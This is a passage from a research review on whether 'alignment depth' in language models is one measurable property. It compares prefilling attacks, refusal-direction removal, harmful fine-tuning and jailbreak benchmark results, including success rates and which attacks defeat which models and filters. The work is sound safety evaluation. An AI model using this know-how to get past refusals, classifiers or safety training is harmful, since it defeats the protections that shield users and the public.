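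Other work suggests that safety trained into the activations can be fragile in the weights. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) used activation probes to guide safety training. The resulting safety didn't survive fine-tuning on 400 conversations, even when all of them were harmless. The starting models had already lost their built-in refusals, and the safety training changed their weights only slightly. The paper suggests that fine-tuning may have overridden this small change, but it did not test that explanation.

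Even two fine-tuning tests can respond differently to the same change in training. Li, Tang and colleagues trained two versions of a model to reflect on the safety of text, one only in post-training and the other from pre-training onward. Both withstood harmless fine-tuning. Under harmful fine-tuning, the post-training-only version quickly lost the behaviour, while the other was more robust. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) separates two outcomes of a single harmful fine-tuning attack, the safety of the answers and the number of refusals the model retains. It combines a defence that mainly affects the safety of answers with one that mainly affects refusals.

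### Scoring by level or by increase

Kuo and colleagues also compared prefilling with removal on three models. On BeaverTails, prefilling succeeded 20% of the time on the undefended model, 6% on SEAM and 9% on TAR, while removal succeeded 85%, 73% and 26% of the time. The undefended model did worst on both tests, but SEAM did best on prefilling and TAR did best on removal. A different judge scored these answers, which is presumably the main reason TAR's removal result is 26% here and 83% above.

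The results on HarmBench, another set of requests, show how much the conclusion can depend on the scoring.

| Version | No attack | Prefilling | Removal | Increase, prefilling | Increase, removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| undefended | 7% | 11% | 97% | +4 | +90 |
| SEAM | 1% | 10% | 93% | +9 | +92 |
| TAR | 29% | 27% | 33% | −2 | +4 |

The same data give different rank correlations between the prefilling and removal tests, depending on how the models are ranked. If they are ranked by ASR under attack, TAR is worst on prefilling and best on removal, and the correlation is −0.5. If they are ranked by the increase in ASR over no attack, TAR is first, the undefended model second and SEAM third on both tests, so the correlation is 1.

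As with scores after fine-tuning, the level matters more to someone choosing a model. The increase is closer to the idea of depth, but it makes a model that was unsafe from the start look better. TAR answered 29% of these harmful requests without any attack, four times as many as the undefended model, so prefilling had less room to raise the rate.

A third option is to estimate the share of initial refusals that an attack overturned, by dividing the increase by the share of requests that the model didn't answer harmfully before. This puts TAR first on both tests but swaps the other two on the removal test, and the correlation becomes 0.5. A better version would follow each request and count how many changed from refusal to compliance. For now, it is best to report both the level and the increase, as *Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026) does. There, prefilling raised the ASR of an ordinarily trained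 Gemma-2-2B by 58.63 points to 65.12%, and that of Llama-3.1-8B by 39.50 points to 42.64%, so the choice of score didn't affect the models' order.

Scoring alone does not explain the disagreement on HarmBench. Kuo and colleagues' results allow the same comparison in seven settings, each with three versions of a model.

| Model and requests | Correlation by level | Correlation by increase |
|---|---|---|
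| Llama 8B, HarmBench | −0.5 | 1 |
| Llama 8B, AdvBench | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Llama 8B, BeaverTails | 0.5 | 0.87 |
| Llama 3B, BeaverTails | 1 | 1 |
| Llama 1B, BeaverTails | 1 | 1 or 0.5 |
| Gemma 1B, BeaverTails | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen 1–2B, BeaverTails | −0.5 | −1 |

There are two values because the paper gives two sets of SEAM results for the 1B Llama model. On AdvBench the tests disagree whichever score we use. In the smaller Llama and Gemma models they mostly agree, and in Qwen they disagree again. With only three versions to rank, two unrelated tests would give the same ranking one time in six. Some of the gaps are also tiny, such as 10% against 11% for prefilling on HarmBench.

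TAR's removal result is also uncertain, because Kuo and colleagues report it as 33% on HarmBench in one table and 77% in two others. They tried 96 combinations of layer and strength and counted a request as broken if any of them worked. The higher figure is more plausible, because five random combinations alone reached 52%, and trying all 96 can't break fewer requests than trying five of them. The three versions rank in the same order with either figure, but the higher one means TAR blocks fewer than a quarter of removal attacks rather than most of them.

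The number of attempts can also change which defense ranks higher. With one random combination, removal succeeded 5% of the time against SEAM and 30% against TAR. With 20 combinations the figures were 56% and 66%, and with all 96 they were 93% and 77%. SEAM therefore looks better than TAR against an attacker who tries only a few combinations, but worse against one who tries them all.

Lost capability may explain part of TAR's apparent resistance. TAR's score on a general-knowledge exam, where guessing gives 25%, fell from 68.0% to 47.4%. TamperBench found similar damage. SEAM lost only 5 points, so this problem affects it less.

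### Joint improvement without a common ranking

*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* shows how training can improve results on two tests together even when a different model does best on each. Its method looks for tokens that the base model rates as more likely than the safety-trained model does once a harmful answer is under way. Training then penalises those tokens and pushes the model's predictions further from the base model's. The table shows how often prefilling succeeds and what share of answers are harmful after harmless fine-tuning, both with and without this extra safety training.

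| Model | Prefilling, before | Prefilling, after | Fine-tuning, before | Fine-tuning, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 23.0% | 0.5% | 21.4% | 4.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90.1% | 14.8% | 25.3% | 12.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.9% | 44.3% | 24.7% | 13.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 96.1% | 16.4% | 10.7% | 4.7% |

Both results improved in all four models after the extra training, as the common-cause reading predicts. But before this training, the models' prefilling results did not predict their results after fine-tuning. Qwen3 was the worst of the four on prefilling and the best after fine-tuning, and the rank correlation between the two results was −0.2. After the extra training, the correlation was 0.8.

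Whether the models that improved most on one test also improved most on the other depends on how improvement is measured. In percentage points, the rank correlation between the two improvements is −0.8, because Llama-2 had little room to improve on prefilling and Qwen3 had little room to improve on fine-tuning. As a proportion of the starting value, the correlation is +0.8. Four models are too few to show which measure describes the relationship better.

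Results on both tests could also have improved because the training is broad. Most of the tokens the method penalises are punctuation, formatting and common words, and it changes the model's predictions throughout the answer. Training this broad might strengthen two separate protections at once, just as DeepRefusal improved results on both prefilling and removal by training for each.

More limited interventions in the same paper improved results on direct requests but not on prefilling. Harmless fine-tuning left Llama-3.1-8B answering 25.5% of direct harmful requests. Two existing methods for preserving safety lowered this to 8.1% and 11.0%, and both kept the rate at zero in Llama-2. In the paper's prefilling comparison, models protected by these methods still failed 69.3% and 73.4% of the time, compared with 47.4% for the model before fine-tuning. A developer who checked only direct requests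 would have thought the safety training was largely intact.

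## Whether depth tests predict jailbreak resistance

Most people who try to jailbreak a model can only send it text. A depth test helps assess the risk from these people only if it predicts how well the model resists text attacks, ideally including ones nobody has thought of yet. If a model's resistance changes with the attack, the judge or the training run, a single depth score can't predict all the results.

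### Agreement among safety benchmarks

Safety benchmarks with the same stated purpose often rank models differently. Desai and colleagues ran 53 chat models on 56 benchmarks and analysed the 48 that gave usable rankings. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was meant to measure, then measured how well the rankings in each group agreed. Capability benchmarks, such as those for reasoning, agreed consistently. Refusal benchmarks often had correlations near or below zero, as did benchmarks for bias and for detecting unsafe content. The findings held for models released before and after October 2024.

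The models' individual answers suggest a little more agreement. Desai and colleagues predicted answers on pairs of benchmarks, giving each model either one ability score for both benchmarks or a separate score for each. They measured accuracy on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. Separate scores improved accuracy by 0.012 for pairs of capability benchmarks with the same purpose, 0.021 for pairs of refusal benchmarks and 0.062 for a refusal benchmark paired with an over-refusal benchmark. The small gain for pairs of refusal benchmarks suggests that these benchmarks have something in common, even though they often rank models differently.

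How two benchmarks are scored may affect their correlation more than whether they measure the same concept. Desai and colleagues fitted a regression to predict how closely any two benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension or refusal would correlate. Sharing a score format had a coefficient of 0.275, compared with 0.138 for sharing a concept. When they distinguished only between benchmarks graded by a language model and all others, the format coefficient rose to 0.526 and sharing a concept no longer helped predict the correlation. The regression can't cleanly separate the effects of format and concept if most refusal benchmarks use a language model as judge and most reasoning benchmarks don't. But one multiple-choice refusal benchmark did group with other multiple-choice tests instead of with other refusal tests. A shared judge could similarly inflate the agreement between a prefilling test and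 a jailbreak test.

### Which prompts break a model, and how often

Two models trained in the same way can be vulnerable to different jailbreaks. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) started with three separately trained base models for each of 25 pre-training datasets. They safety-trained two copies of each base model on the same examples in different orders, which produced 150 models with 1 billion parameters each. Each model answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times. For each pair of models, they correlated how often each prompt got past refusal, correcting for the noise of having only 20 answers per prompt.

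| What the two models share | Correlation across prompts | Same best attack template | A lead of 10–20 points between templates reverses |
|---|---|---|---|
| the base model | 0.984 | 67% | 2.2% |
| only the pre-training data | 0.811 | 27% | 25.3% |
| neither | 0.779 | not reported | 26.6% |

The set had 91 templates, which are reusable wrappers for harmful requests. The template that worked best against one model was usually not the best against another model pre-trained on the same data. Switching to a model pre-trained on different data made little further difference.

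Repeating pre-training with the same random seed didn't reproduce a model's weak spots. Chang and colleagues repeated one pre-training run twice with the same starting weights and data order. After safety training, the weak spots of the original and the two reruns had an average correlation of 0.844, much closer to the figure for separate runs than to the figure for models sharing a base model. Tiny differences in GPU arithmetic were apparently enough to change which jailbreaks worked.

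These correlations compare prompts, not models, so they don't show whether a ranking of models is stable. They are high partly because some prompts work on nearly every model and others on almost none. On a subset where the researchers could subtract each template's average strength and each request's average difficulty, the gap in correlation between models with the same base and models with only the same data grew from 0.210 to 0.525.

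A model's rank depends on how often it breaks overall. The pre-training data accounted for 49% of the variation in this average, the base model for 32% and the order of the safety examples for 19%. These shares imply that two models with the same base would correlate at about 0.81 in how often they break, and two with only the same data at about 0.49. Both figures are rough because the intervals are wide (12% to 70% for the data). But they suggest that developers should be careful about applying one model's depth test result to a retrained version.

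Differences between training runs are a bigger problem when the models are similar. In this experiment, the averages for the 25 datasets had a standard deviation of only 3.5 points, and comparing one model from each of two datasets gave the wrong order 23.4% of the time. Commercial models can differ by tens of points, and no plausible difference between runs would reverse their order. The models in the experiment were also very small, and the automatic judge missed many refusals, giving an average non-refusal rate of 52.8%, compared with 27.8% in an audit against human labels. The main pattern doesn't seem to come from the judge, though, because models with a shared base also agreed more when people labelled 1,200 answers by hand.

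### Reversals between attacks

Which model resists jailbreaks better can depend on the attack. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, which ran 30 attacks on ten models, attacks that adapt to the model's answers succeeded 71.5% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-4 and 26.8% against its much newer GPT-5.1. Attacks that generate many candidate prompts and keep the best succeeded 45.0% of the time against GPT-4 and 50.9% against GPT-5.1, so at least one of these attacks worked better on the newer model.

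Most of GPT-5.1's weakness to the second group comes from one method. Two of the group's five attacks are variants of this method, and they succeeded 94% and 90% of the time. The other three averaged about 24%. The more successful variant worked every time on Qwen3-14B but never on gpt-oss-120b, which was highly vulnerable to a different attack. A depth test might predict the average success rate of many attacks on a model, but it would have to be very specific to predict which particular attacks the model is vulnerable to.

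The ranking of attacks also depends on how researchers measure success. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested eight attacks on three open-weight models. The measured success rate of translating requests into languages with little training data was 96.0% when they searched responses for refusal phrases and 2.7% when a language model graded the responses with a detailed rubric. Changing the number and arrangement of attempts reversed the order of two other attacks. A correlation between depth and jailbreak resistance therefore means little unless researchers state which attacks they used, how many attempts they allowed and how they judged success.

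### The same model in another role

Ordinary instructions can change a model's resistance to jailbreaks as much as switching to another model. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) kept the jailbreak prompts fixed and changed only the system prompt, the standing instructions that tell a model what role to play. The paper tested seven models from 2023 and 2024, using descriptions of five personality traits with no obvious connection to safety. For 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one description raised the attack success rate above its default level.

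The table gives ASRs on 50 harmful requests for an attack that uses the model's token probabilities to refine its prompts.

| Model | Default | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2% | 14% | 58% | 16% | 10% | 44% |
| Llama-2-13B | 14% | 38% | 14% | 18% | 6% | 22% |
| Llama-3-8B | 88% | 84% | 76% | 80% | 72% | 72% |
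| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 82% | 86% | 38% | 52% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92% | 96% | 90% | 94% | 96% | 92% |
| Vicuna-7B | 96% | 98% | 94% | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| Mistral-7B | 98% | 100% | 92% | 96% | 98% | 98% |

Park and colleagues conclude that resistance is highly fragile, which is true of the levels of resistance but much less true of how the models rank. The rank correlation between the default column and each of the others, calculated here from the published figures, is between 0.92 and 0.96. In every column, the two Llama-2 models are the most resistant and the same three others are at 90% or above. The order of the two Llama-2 models does depend on the role, with the smaller one looking far more resistant by default (2% against 14%) but far less resistant when told to be conscientious (58% against 14%).

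More practical instructions have similar effects. For Llama-2-13B, 15 role descriptions from a public collection changed the ASR by −10 to +50 points, and a philosophy tutor role raised it most. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, gave the newer Gemma-3-4B 100 different system prompts, and its ASR ranged from 22.1% to 79.6%. Developers usually run depth tests without knowing what role a customer will give the model. A test that tracks only the default behaviour could rank very different models correctly by ASR and still predict the risk in a particular product poorly.

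### Capability as a rival explanation

A model can resist a jailbreak because it lacks the ability to follow the prompt. *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) took answers from a model's earlier layers instead of its last one, so "depth" in its title refers to layers. Llama-3 was least capable and hardest to jailbreak when answers came from the earliest layer tested, and most capable and easiest to jailbreak when the full model was used. The paper attributes the resistance at the earliest layer mainly to a lack of ability rather than a separate safety mechanism.

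Across complete models, capability seems only weakly linked to jailbreak resistance. In their audit of agent-safety benchmarks, Wang and colleagues compared exam scores with safety under three jailbreak templates. The rank correlation was +0.08 across 21 models and +0.34 (interval 0.03 to 0.60) across an expanded set of 41, so the more capable models were, if anything, slightly safer. If a depth test correlated strongly with jailbreak resistance in a set like this, it would therefore probably be measuring something besides exam ability. But exams on stored knowledge may miss other relevant abilities, such as following a long and complicated prompt.

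Wang and colleagues did find a test that predicted jailbreak resistance after they adjusted for exam scores. AgentHarm gives a model tools and a harmful task with several steps, and measures how much of the task it completes, so a model that tries and fails counts as safe. Across 19 models, safety on AgentHarm correlated at +0.72 with safety under the jailbreaks (interval 0.17 to 0.97). This is not very surprising, because both tests measure whether a model does harmful things on request.

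The ability to recognise danger did not predict jailbreak safety. In R-Judge, a model reads records of other agents' behaviour and labels them safe or unsafe. Two ways of scoring R-Judge correlated with jailbreak safety at −0.11 and −0.20 after the same adjustment. The sample is too small to rule out a modest positive link, but the contrast with AgentHarm fits the evidence from activations that a model can detect harm and still comply. As a predictor, a probe that detects harmful text may be more like R-Judge than AgentHarm.

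A useful depth test can also look like a poor predictor if the jailbreak test doesn't separate the models well. With only one jailbreak template, 11 of 22 models refused every request, and AgentHarm's correlation with the jailbreak results was +0.50. Averaging three templates left no model with a perfect score and raised the correlation to +0.72.

Models from the same developer were also similarly safe against jailbreaks at a given level of exam ability. Across seven developers, the developer accounted for roughly half of the variation in rank (an effect size of 0.57). If a depth test also differs mainly between developers, a dozen models from three companies provide much less evidence than a dozen unrelated models would.

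### The prediction to beat

The simplest way to predict how a model will do on thousands of jailbreaks is to test it on a few dozen. Helm and colleagues collected answers from 79 models to 2,622 prompts, most of them jailbreaks. They repeatedly treated 50 models as known and predicted the attack success rates of the other 29 from their answers to a small random sample of the prompts.

One prediction was the model's attack success rate (ASR) on the sample. Another used software to convert each answer into numbers that reflect its meaning, place models with similar answers close together, and predict a new model's ASR from those of its neighbours. A combination of the two identified the most vulnerable quarter of models with an average precision of 0.84 from ten prompts and 0.94 from 50, compared with about 0.25 for random guessing.

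With five prompts, the combination's average error was about 5 points smaller than that of the sample ASR alone. With 50 prompts, the advantage was only 0.3 points, so counting successes worked nearly as well. Placing models by their answers to harmless questions predicted ASRs about as well as using a typical category of harmful prompts. The researchers suggest that the method captures a model's general behaviour. Its accuracy may partly come from similarities between models with a common ancestor or similar training, although it did better than predicting each model's ASR from its developer's average.

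A depth test therefore has to add information to a cheap sample, and a respectable correlation with the ASR doesn't guarantee that. Suppose the ASR on 50 jailbreaks correlates at 0.9 with the full ASR, and a depth test correlates at 0.6 with each of them. The correlation between depth and the full ASR, with the sample held constant, is then

(0.6 − 0.9 × 0.6) / √[(1 − 0.9²)(1 − 0.6²)] = 0.17.

The depth test would explain only about 3% of the variation that the sample left unexplained.

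Helm and colleagues' sample had a large advantage because it came from the same collection of prompts as the outcome. It might do much worse at predicting a new kind of attack, such as the method that broke GPT-5.1 over 90% of the time. A depth test could be most useful for predicting such attacks, if a model's reaction to being disturbed reveals weaknesses that known jailbreaks miss. The unlearning experiments gave this idea a little support, since tampering results slightly improved predictions of the worst text attack.

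### Prefilling, sampling and activation scores as predictors

A short literature search up to early December 2026 found no study that correlates prefilling, sampling or representation scores with jailbreak success across many independently trained models. The search didn't cover system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, and a more thorough search might find such a study. The existing evidence is indirect and suggests that the usual prefilling test would need changes before it could rank current models.

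One problem is that nearly every open-weight model fails prefill tests. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) tested 50 models with 23 kinds of prefilled opening and five variants of each. The attack success rate, counting a request as a success if any opening worked, approached 100% for nearly all of the recent large models. Scores this similar can't predict which of those models will resist a text attack.

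Using one kind of opening at a time separates the models better, but the result then depends on which kind is used. Generic agreement worked 19.6% of the time on average across six recent models, while the most effective kind worked 73.7% of the time. The position of the opening also matters. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b writes out its reasoning before its answer. Openings placed in the reasoning succeeded on 25% of requests, and openings placed in the answer after an empty reasoning stage succeeded on at least 99%. The same model had the lowest average ASR of the ten in *Jailbreak Foundry*. Its prefilling result could therefore match its resistance to text attacks or contradict it, depending on where the tester put the opening.

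Struppek and colleagues also sent each request 115 times without an opening, which amounts to a sampling test. Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2-Thinking was among the models that refused most consistently, and GLM-4.7 refused less consistently. But with the single most effective kind of opening, Kimi-K2-Thinking's ASR was over 90%, compared with 74% for GLM-4.7. The sampling and prefilling tests therefore rank these two models in opposite orders. Neither test includes a text jailbreak, so the results don't show which test better predicts jailbreak resistance.

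Training against text attacks doesn't reliably fix prefilling either. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a defence designed for jailbreaks in the prompt. Across five models, it lowered the average attack success rate under prefilling from 49.6% to 21.7%, but prefilling still succeeded against Llama-3-8B between 83.5% and 87.5% of the time. The two kinds of resistance seem to have something in common, but a developer can't infer one from the other for a particular model.

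Activations have been better at predicting which jailbreaks two models share than at predicting which model is safer. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) compared 20 open-weight models using 10,329 jailbreak prompts. It measured how similar two models were by checking whether they placed the same prompts close together in their representations of 10,000 harmless prompts. When two models were very similar by this measure, the prompts that worked best on one always predicted well what worked on the other. Less similar models shared weaknesses only some of the time.

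Angell and colleagues then trained one model to imitate another's answers to harmless prompts. This made the two models' representations more similar, and jailbreaks found on the imitator worked better on the original. The experiment is good evidence that shared representations help jailbreaks transfer. It is little evidence of which model is safer, because the measure of transfer depends on how the prompts rank, not on how often they succeed. Jailbreaks could succeed twice as often on one model as on another even if the prompts ranked in the same order on both.

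Park and colleagues came closer to predicting ASR from activations, but only within Llama-2-13B. They trained a probe to separate successful from failed jailbreaks just before the model began its answer. Across the default and the five personalities, the average probe score correlated with ASR at 0.94, but they had trained the probe on those same six conditions. On the role descriptions from the public collection, the correlation fell to 0.61, which is still useful for deciding which system prompts to worry about. Ranking models would require scores that are comparable between networks with different activations, and this experiment doesn't provide them.

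### Filters around the model

A company that runs a commercial chatbot may filter the model's inputs and outputs, so a user can face these filters as well as the model's own training. Prefilling, fine-tuning and representation tests usually leave the filters out. Struppek and colleagues point out that closed models can rely on such filters, but anyone who runs an open-weight model can switch them off.

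Suppose a filter catches a share c of the harmful answers that a model would otherwise give. The ASR for the whole system is then

system ASR = model ASR × (1 − c).

Suppose one model fails on 40% of attacks but has a filter that catches 95% of those failures, while another fails on only 10% but has no filter. The system attack success rate (ASR) is 2% for the first and 10% for the second. A depth test would rightly rank the second model as more resistant, but the first system would be harder to jailbreak. The filter's catch rate (c) will also vary with the attack, because a disguise that gets a request past the model may also get it past the filter.

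Some attacks that defeat a model don't affect the filter. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026), a study of prefilling in models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, recommends a safety classifier that reads the user's prompt. Prefilling changes the answer but not the prompt, so the classifier receives the same harmful request either way. A poor prefilling score is therefore weak evidence of how well a system with a good classifier of this kind resists jailbreaks. Where harmful text appears in the output can also matter. When Struppek and colleagues attacked reasoning models, most of the harmful content often appeared in the reasoning, followed by a refusal in the final answer. They counted these cases as successes, but a service that hides the reasoning would show the user only the refusal.

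A correlation study can also unintentionally include the effect of filters in its outcome. Helm and colleagues accessed their models through a commercial interface and counted a request as refused if the provider had blocked it. That makes sense for a customer, who cares whether the harmful answer arrives, but in a test of depth it mixes the model's resistance with the provider's. A depth score for the weights alone could then look like a poor predictor even if it measured them perfectly.

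For the strongest commercial systems, the effort an attack takes may be a better measure than the share of attacks that succeed. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates what an attacker would have to spend to find one universal jailbreak, a single method that works across a domain of harmful requests. The paper argues that dividing total spending by the number of jailbreaks found is too crude, because an attacker needs only one and many of those found may be minor variants of each other. Cost can distinguish two systems that both refuse nearly every harmful request, as long as testers eventually break them. If testers never break a system, the money spent is only a lower limit on the cost of a jailbreak.

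The cost estimate still depends on the leaderboard's automatic judge. In a check against human labels, the judge missed 21 of 85 positive cases (24.7%) for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, all 100 labelled cases were negative, so the check couldn't measure how often the judge would miss a successful jailbreak of that model.

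## One property, several properties or a family of them

The argument for treating alignment depth as a single property has three premises:

1. The known weaknesses of safety training share a cause.
2. A shared cause makes models vary together, so a model that does well on one depth test tends to do well on the others.
3. What the tests have in common is what people who talk about depth need to know.

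The evidence for a shared cause is fairly good. The step from a shared cause to a shared ranking is much weaker.

### Whether the weaknesses share a cause

The best evidence for a shared cause is that when Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2 to recover from harmful openings, it also did better on tests that didn't resemble the training. Xie and colleagues go further and write that nearly all recent jailbreaks exploit models' reliance on the first few tokens.

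*What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2024) provides evidence against a shared cause. The researchers trained probes on nine types of jailbreak and tested them on a tenth. Average accuracy was usually below 70%, and probes often did worse than guessing. The paper concludes that different jailbreaks exploit different features of the prompt. That doesn't rule out a shared cause, because attacks that affect a model in different ways could still succeed by producing the same compliant opening.

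Chua and colleagues report that role-play, rewriting and code disguises suppressed different combinations of the harmfulness and refusal signals. On their account, all three still committed the model to complying before it could start a refusal. For role-play and rewriting, a strong refusal signal did appear during the answer, but too late to change its course. A developer can treat this as one weakness when fixing how the model opens its answer, but has three to fix in how the model reads the prompt.

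The broadest candidate for a shared cause is language models' tendency to continue text the way it began. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* uses it to explain both prefilling and harmful text in the middle of a refusal. But every model that writes one token at a time has this tendency to some degree, so its presence alone can't explain why one model is safer than another. Refusal that fails under prefilling can also still be hard to disable from inside the model. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, prefilling removed refusal when none of the internal interventions tested could.

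### Whether a shared cause gives a shared ranking

Borsboom and colleagues warn against confusing the processes inside a person with the differences between people. They imagine Einstein completing a number series in an intelligence test. He perceives the numbers, holds them in memory, tries some rules and recognises the pattern. General intelligence describes how people's results differ and isn't one of these steps. A model of those differences doesn't explain how anyone produced an answer.

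Finding one factor across language models would also not prove that the same mechanism operates inside each of them. Borsboom and colleagues cite simulations in which some individuals had one underlying factor, others had two, and so on, yet a statistical model with only one or two factors fit the differences between individuals very well.

A two-step toy model shows how a shared mechanism can produce opposite rankings, as with sampling and prefilling scores. If a language model refuses at the start of its answer with probability e, and recovers later with probability r when it doesn't, it gives harmful answers at a rate of (1 − e)(1 − r) in ordinary use and 1 − r after a prefill.

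| Model | Refuses at start (e) | Recovers later (r) | Harmful, ordinary use | Harmful, after prefill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.9% | 90% |
| B | 0.80 | 0.60 | 8% | 40% |

A is safer in ordinary use and B is safer after a prefill, although both models work in the same way and poor recovery contributes to every failure. Suppose a developer trains both models to recover better, halving 1 − r. The failure rates become 0.45% in ordinary use and 45% after a prefill for A, and 4% and 20% for B. Both rates fall by the same proportion in both models, as the common-cause reading predicts, but the two tests still rank the models in opposite orders.

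Logarithms show how closely the two tests should agree across many models:

ln(ordinary rate) = ln(1 − e) + ln(1 − r)

ln(prefill rate) = ln(1 − r)

If e and r are unrelated across models, the correlation between these two quantities is

s_r / √(s_e² + s_r²),

where s_e and s_r are the standard deviations of ln(1 − e) and ln(1 − r). When these are equal, the correlation is 0.71. When s_e is three times s_r, it falls to 0.32.

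The toy model treats recovery as a single event. *Safety Alignment Depth in Large Language Models* (2025) represents an answer as a Markov chain, a process that moves between states with fixed probabilities, in which refusal is a state the model never leaves once it enters. If the model has a chance q of starting to refuse at each token, the chance that it still hasn't after n tokens is (1 − q)ⁿ. If q is 1%, that chance is 61% after 50 tokens and 13% after 200. The value of r therefore depends on how long the tester lets the model write. Real refusals are less final, since harmful text inserted into a refusal can turn the answer harmful again.

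Real models can share a mechanism and still have different weaknesses. When Chang and colleagues removed the refusal direction from twelve of their small models, vulnerability to plain harmful requests doubled in all twelve. But separately pre-trained models were vulnerable to different jailbreaks. This result does not show that the models' safety ranking reverses, so it only partly supports the toy model.

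*What is causal about individual differences?* (Borsboom, 2015) discusses Weinberger's claim that a latent variable can be a cause only if it has effects within individuals. On that view, if depth causes test results, changing a model's depth should change that model's results. Researchers can test for effects within an individual much more easily in language models than in people.

Borsboom and colleagues point out that platform shoes would let Einstein reach the same shelf as a taller person. The equivalent experiment for depth is to train one model until it matches another on prefilling, then check whether the two also match on the other tests. Xie and colleagues' results come close to this. Recovery examples and circuit breakers both made Llama-3 resist nearly all prefilling, but the two versions were not equally deep, because removing the refusal direction still usually worked on the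 version trained with recovery examples and almost never on the one with circuit breakers. Someone who believes in a single depth could answer that the recovery examples only taught the model to pass one test, but would then need to name a kind of training that changes depth itself.

### Whether users need what the tests share

Suppose a common factor explains half of the variation in how much fine-tuning weakens models' safety. A general depth score would miss the other half, which also matters to a company that plans to fine-tune a model. The fine-tuning test captures both halves, so a company that runs it would gain little from the general score.

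A general score could be more useful against attacks that nobody has invented yet, since no one can test for them directly. This is the best argument for wanting a common factor, but it requires evidence that results carry over to new kinds of attack. *aiXamine* (2026) found an average gap of 47 points between a model's best and worst jailbreak categories, compared with 16.8 points across the categories of its ordinary safety test. It concludes that resistance to one style of jailbreak offers "almost no guarantee" of resistance to another. A large gap doesn't establish that, because the same category could be the hardest for every model.

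Model rankings seem to carry over better to new requests than to new attacks. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) ran the same attacks on two sets of harmful requests, HarmBench and JailbreakBench, and found that the model rankings agreed almost perfectly. For two of the attacks, the only change was that one pair of closely ranked models swapped places. This agreement is closer to reliability than to validity in Campbell and Fiske's sense, because the method stayed the same.

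### Four hypotheses and what they predict

The tests might all measure a single factor, but there are at least three other ways to understand them. They might measure a few related properties, such as depth in the response, in the activations and in the weights. Depth might instead be an index that testers build from separate properties with no common cause. Or there might be nothing worth measuring beyond the result of each test.

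| Hypothesis | Correlations across models | Effect of training for one test | Use of a total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| one factor | positive, in the pattern a single factor requires | improves all tests if it changes depth | estimates depth |
| a few correlated factors | higher within each group of tests than between groups | mostly improves tests in the same group | blurs several properties |
| composite index | any pattern | any pattern | summarises risk for a stated purpose |
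| nothing beyond each test | low, even between similar tests | improves only that test | predicts no better than the most relevant test |

A study needs at least two tests in each group to distinguish one factor from three. Six tests give 15 correlations, three within groups and 12 between groups. If the three within-group correlations are clearly higher than the other 12, a single factor is not enough to explain the results.

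If the tests fall into three related groups, each measuring a different property, it may be impossible to tell whether a more general depth underlies all three. Three groups have only three correlations with each other, so a general factor will usually fit them even if no general property exists. To find out, researchers would need a fourth group of tests, or an intervention that changes the results of all three groups together.

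Existing results don't fit neatly into three groups either. Prefilling and sampling both test the response, but they ranked Kimi-K2-Thinking and GLM-4.7 in opposite orders. Fine-tuning on harmful data and fine-tuning on harmless data both change the weights, but their results often differ. If this pattern held across many models, the number of factors would approach the number of tests.

The three components that Che and colleagues found can't settle whether alignment depth is one property, several or a family of them, because components summarise scores without explaining them. Borsboom (2006), in *The Attack of the Psychometricians*, describes how psychologists overlooked this when they extracted five components from personality tests and treated them as biological causes of behaviour. A model with five common causes later failed to fit the data, even though the tests had been designed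 around the five components.

Correlations also can't distinguish a useful index from a useless one. Desai and colleagues give the example of the Apgar score, which doctors use to summarise a newborn's condition by combining five signs that need not correlate. They suggest that some safety concepts may be similar, in which case weak agreement among safety benchmarks wouldn't necessarily mean poor measurement. An index is useful if its total predicts something. Borsboom and colleagues suggest checking whether socioeconomic status predicts health as a single variable. The equivalent for depth is to check whether a total score predicts harmful answers after release about as well as the separate scores do.

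Strong agreement between the tests wouldn't prove a common cause either. *A dynamical model of general intelligence* (2006) shows that scores on all cognitive tests can correlate positively if mental abilities help each other develop, even with no general intelligence behind them. Van der Maas, Kan and Borsboom argue in *Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously* (2014) that general intelligence would then be an index with no causal role, and that looking for it in the brain would be pointless. Something similar could happen in safety training if learning to recognise harm made it easier to learn to refuse, and vice versa. There would then be no reason to expect a single "depth" feature in the activations.

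The timing of an intervention could help show whether the abilities support each other or share a common cause. If they help each other only while the model is learning, strengthening one early in training should improve the others, but editing it after training should not. If they share a cause, changing it at either time should affect the results of all the tests.

### Why two tests disagree

Tests can disagree for at least five reasons: noise, ceiling effects, scoring, lost capability and different mechanisms. Only the last would show that depth is several properties.

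Noise is the easiest explanation to check when tests disagree. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) scored ten answers to each jailbreak prompt. For nearly one prompt in five, the scores ranged from the lowest possible to the highest. A tester who draws one answer per prompt could easily get a different ranking by repeating the test. The remedy is to draw more answers from more prompts and calculate how consistent the test's results are.

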